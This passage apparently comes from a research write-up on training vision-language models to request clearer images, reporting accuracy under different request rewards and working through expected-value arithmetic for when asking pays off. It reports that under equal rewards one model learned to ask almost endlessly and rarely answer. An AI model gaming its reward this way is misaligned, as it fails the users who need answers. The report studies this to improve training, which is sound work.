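When a request earned the same reward as a correct answer (r = 1), the model asked almost endlessly and rarely answered. With lower rewards for requests, it learned to ask in a way that carried over to unfamiliar material. Its average accuracy across all seven kinds of material rose from 11.0% to 37.4% with r = 0.5 and to 38.6% with r = 0.75, compared with 34.0% for the best of the 22 untrained models. The other trained model, a version of LLaVA-NeXT, improved from 4.5% to 40.7% even at r = 1, with 3.7 requests per picture, so equal rewards don't always lead to excessive asking. Both models remained far below the 75–81% they reached when shown a clear picture from the start.

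A fixed reward also doesn't reflect how much a particular request would help. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly now, and each request carries a penalty of 0.15. If a better picture would raise the chance to 70%, the expected score from asking is 0.55, so the model should answer now. If it would raise the chance to 95%, the expected score is 0.80, so the model should ask. With r = 0.5 the model answers in both cases, and with r = 0.75 it asks in both. Simulating what happens after the request could distinguish the two cases, but if the simulated user is more helpful than a real one, the model will learn to overestimate how much its questions help.
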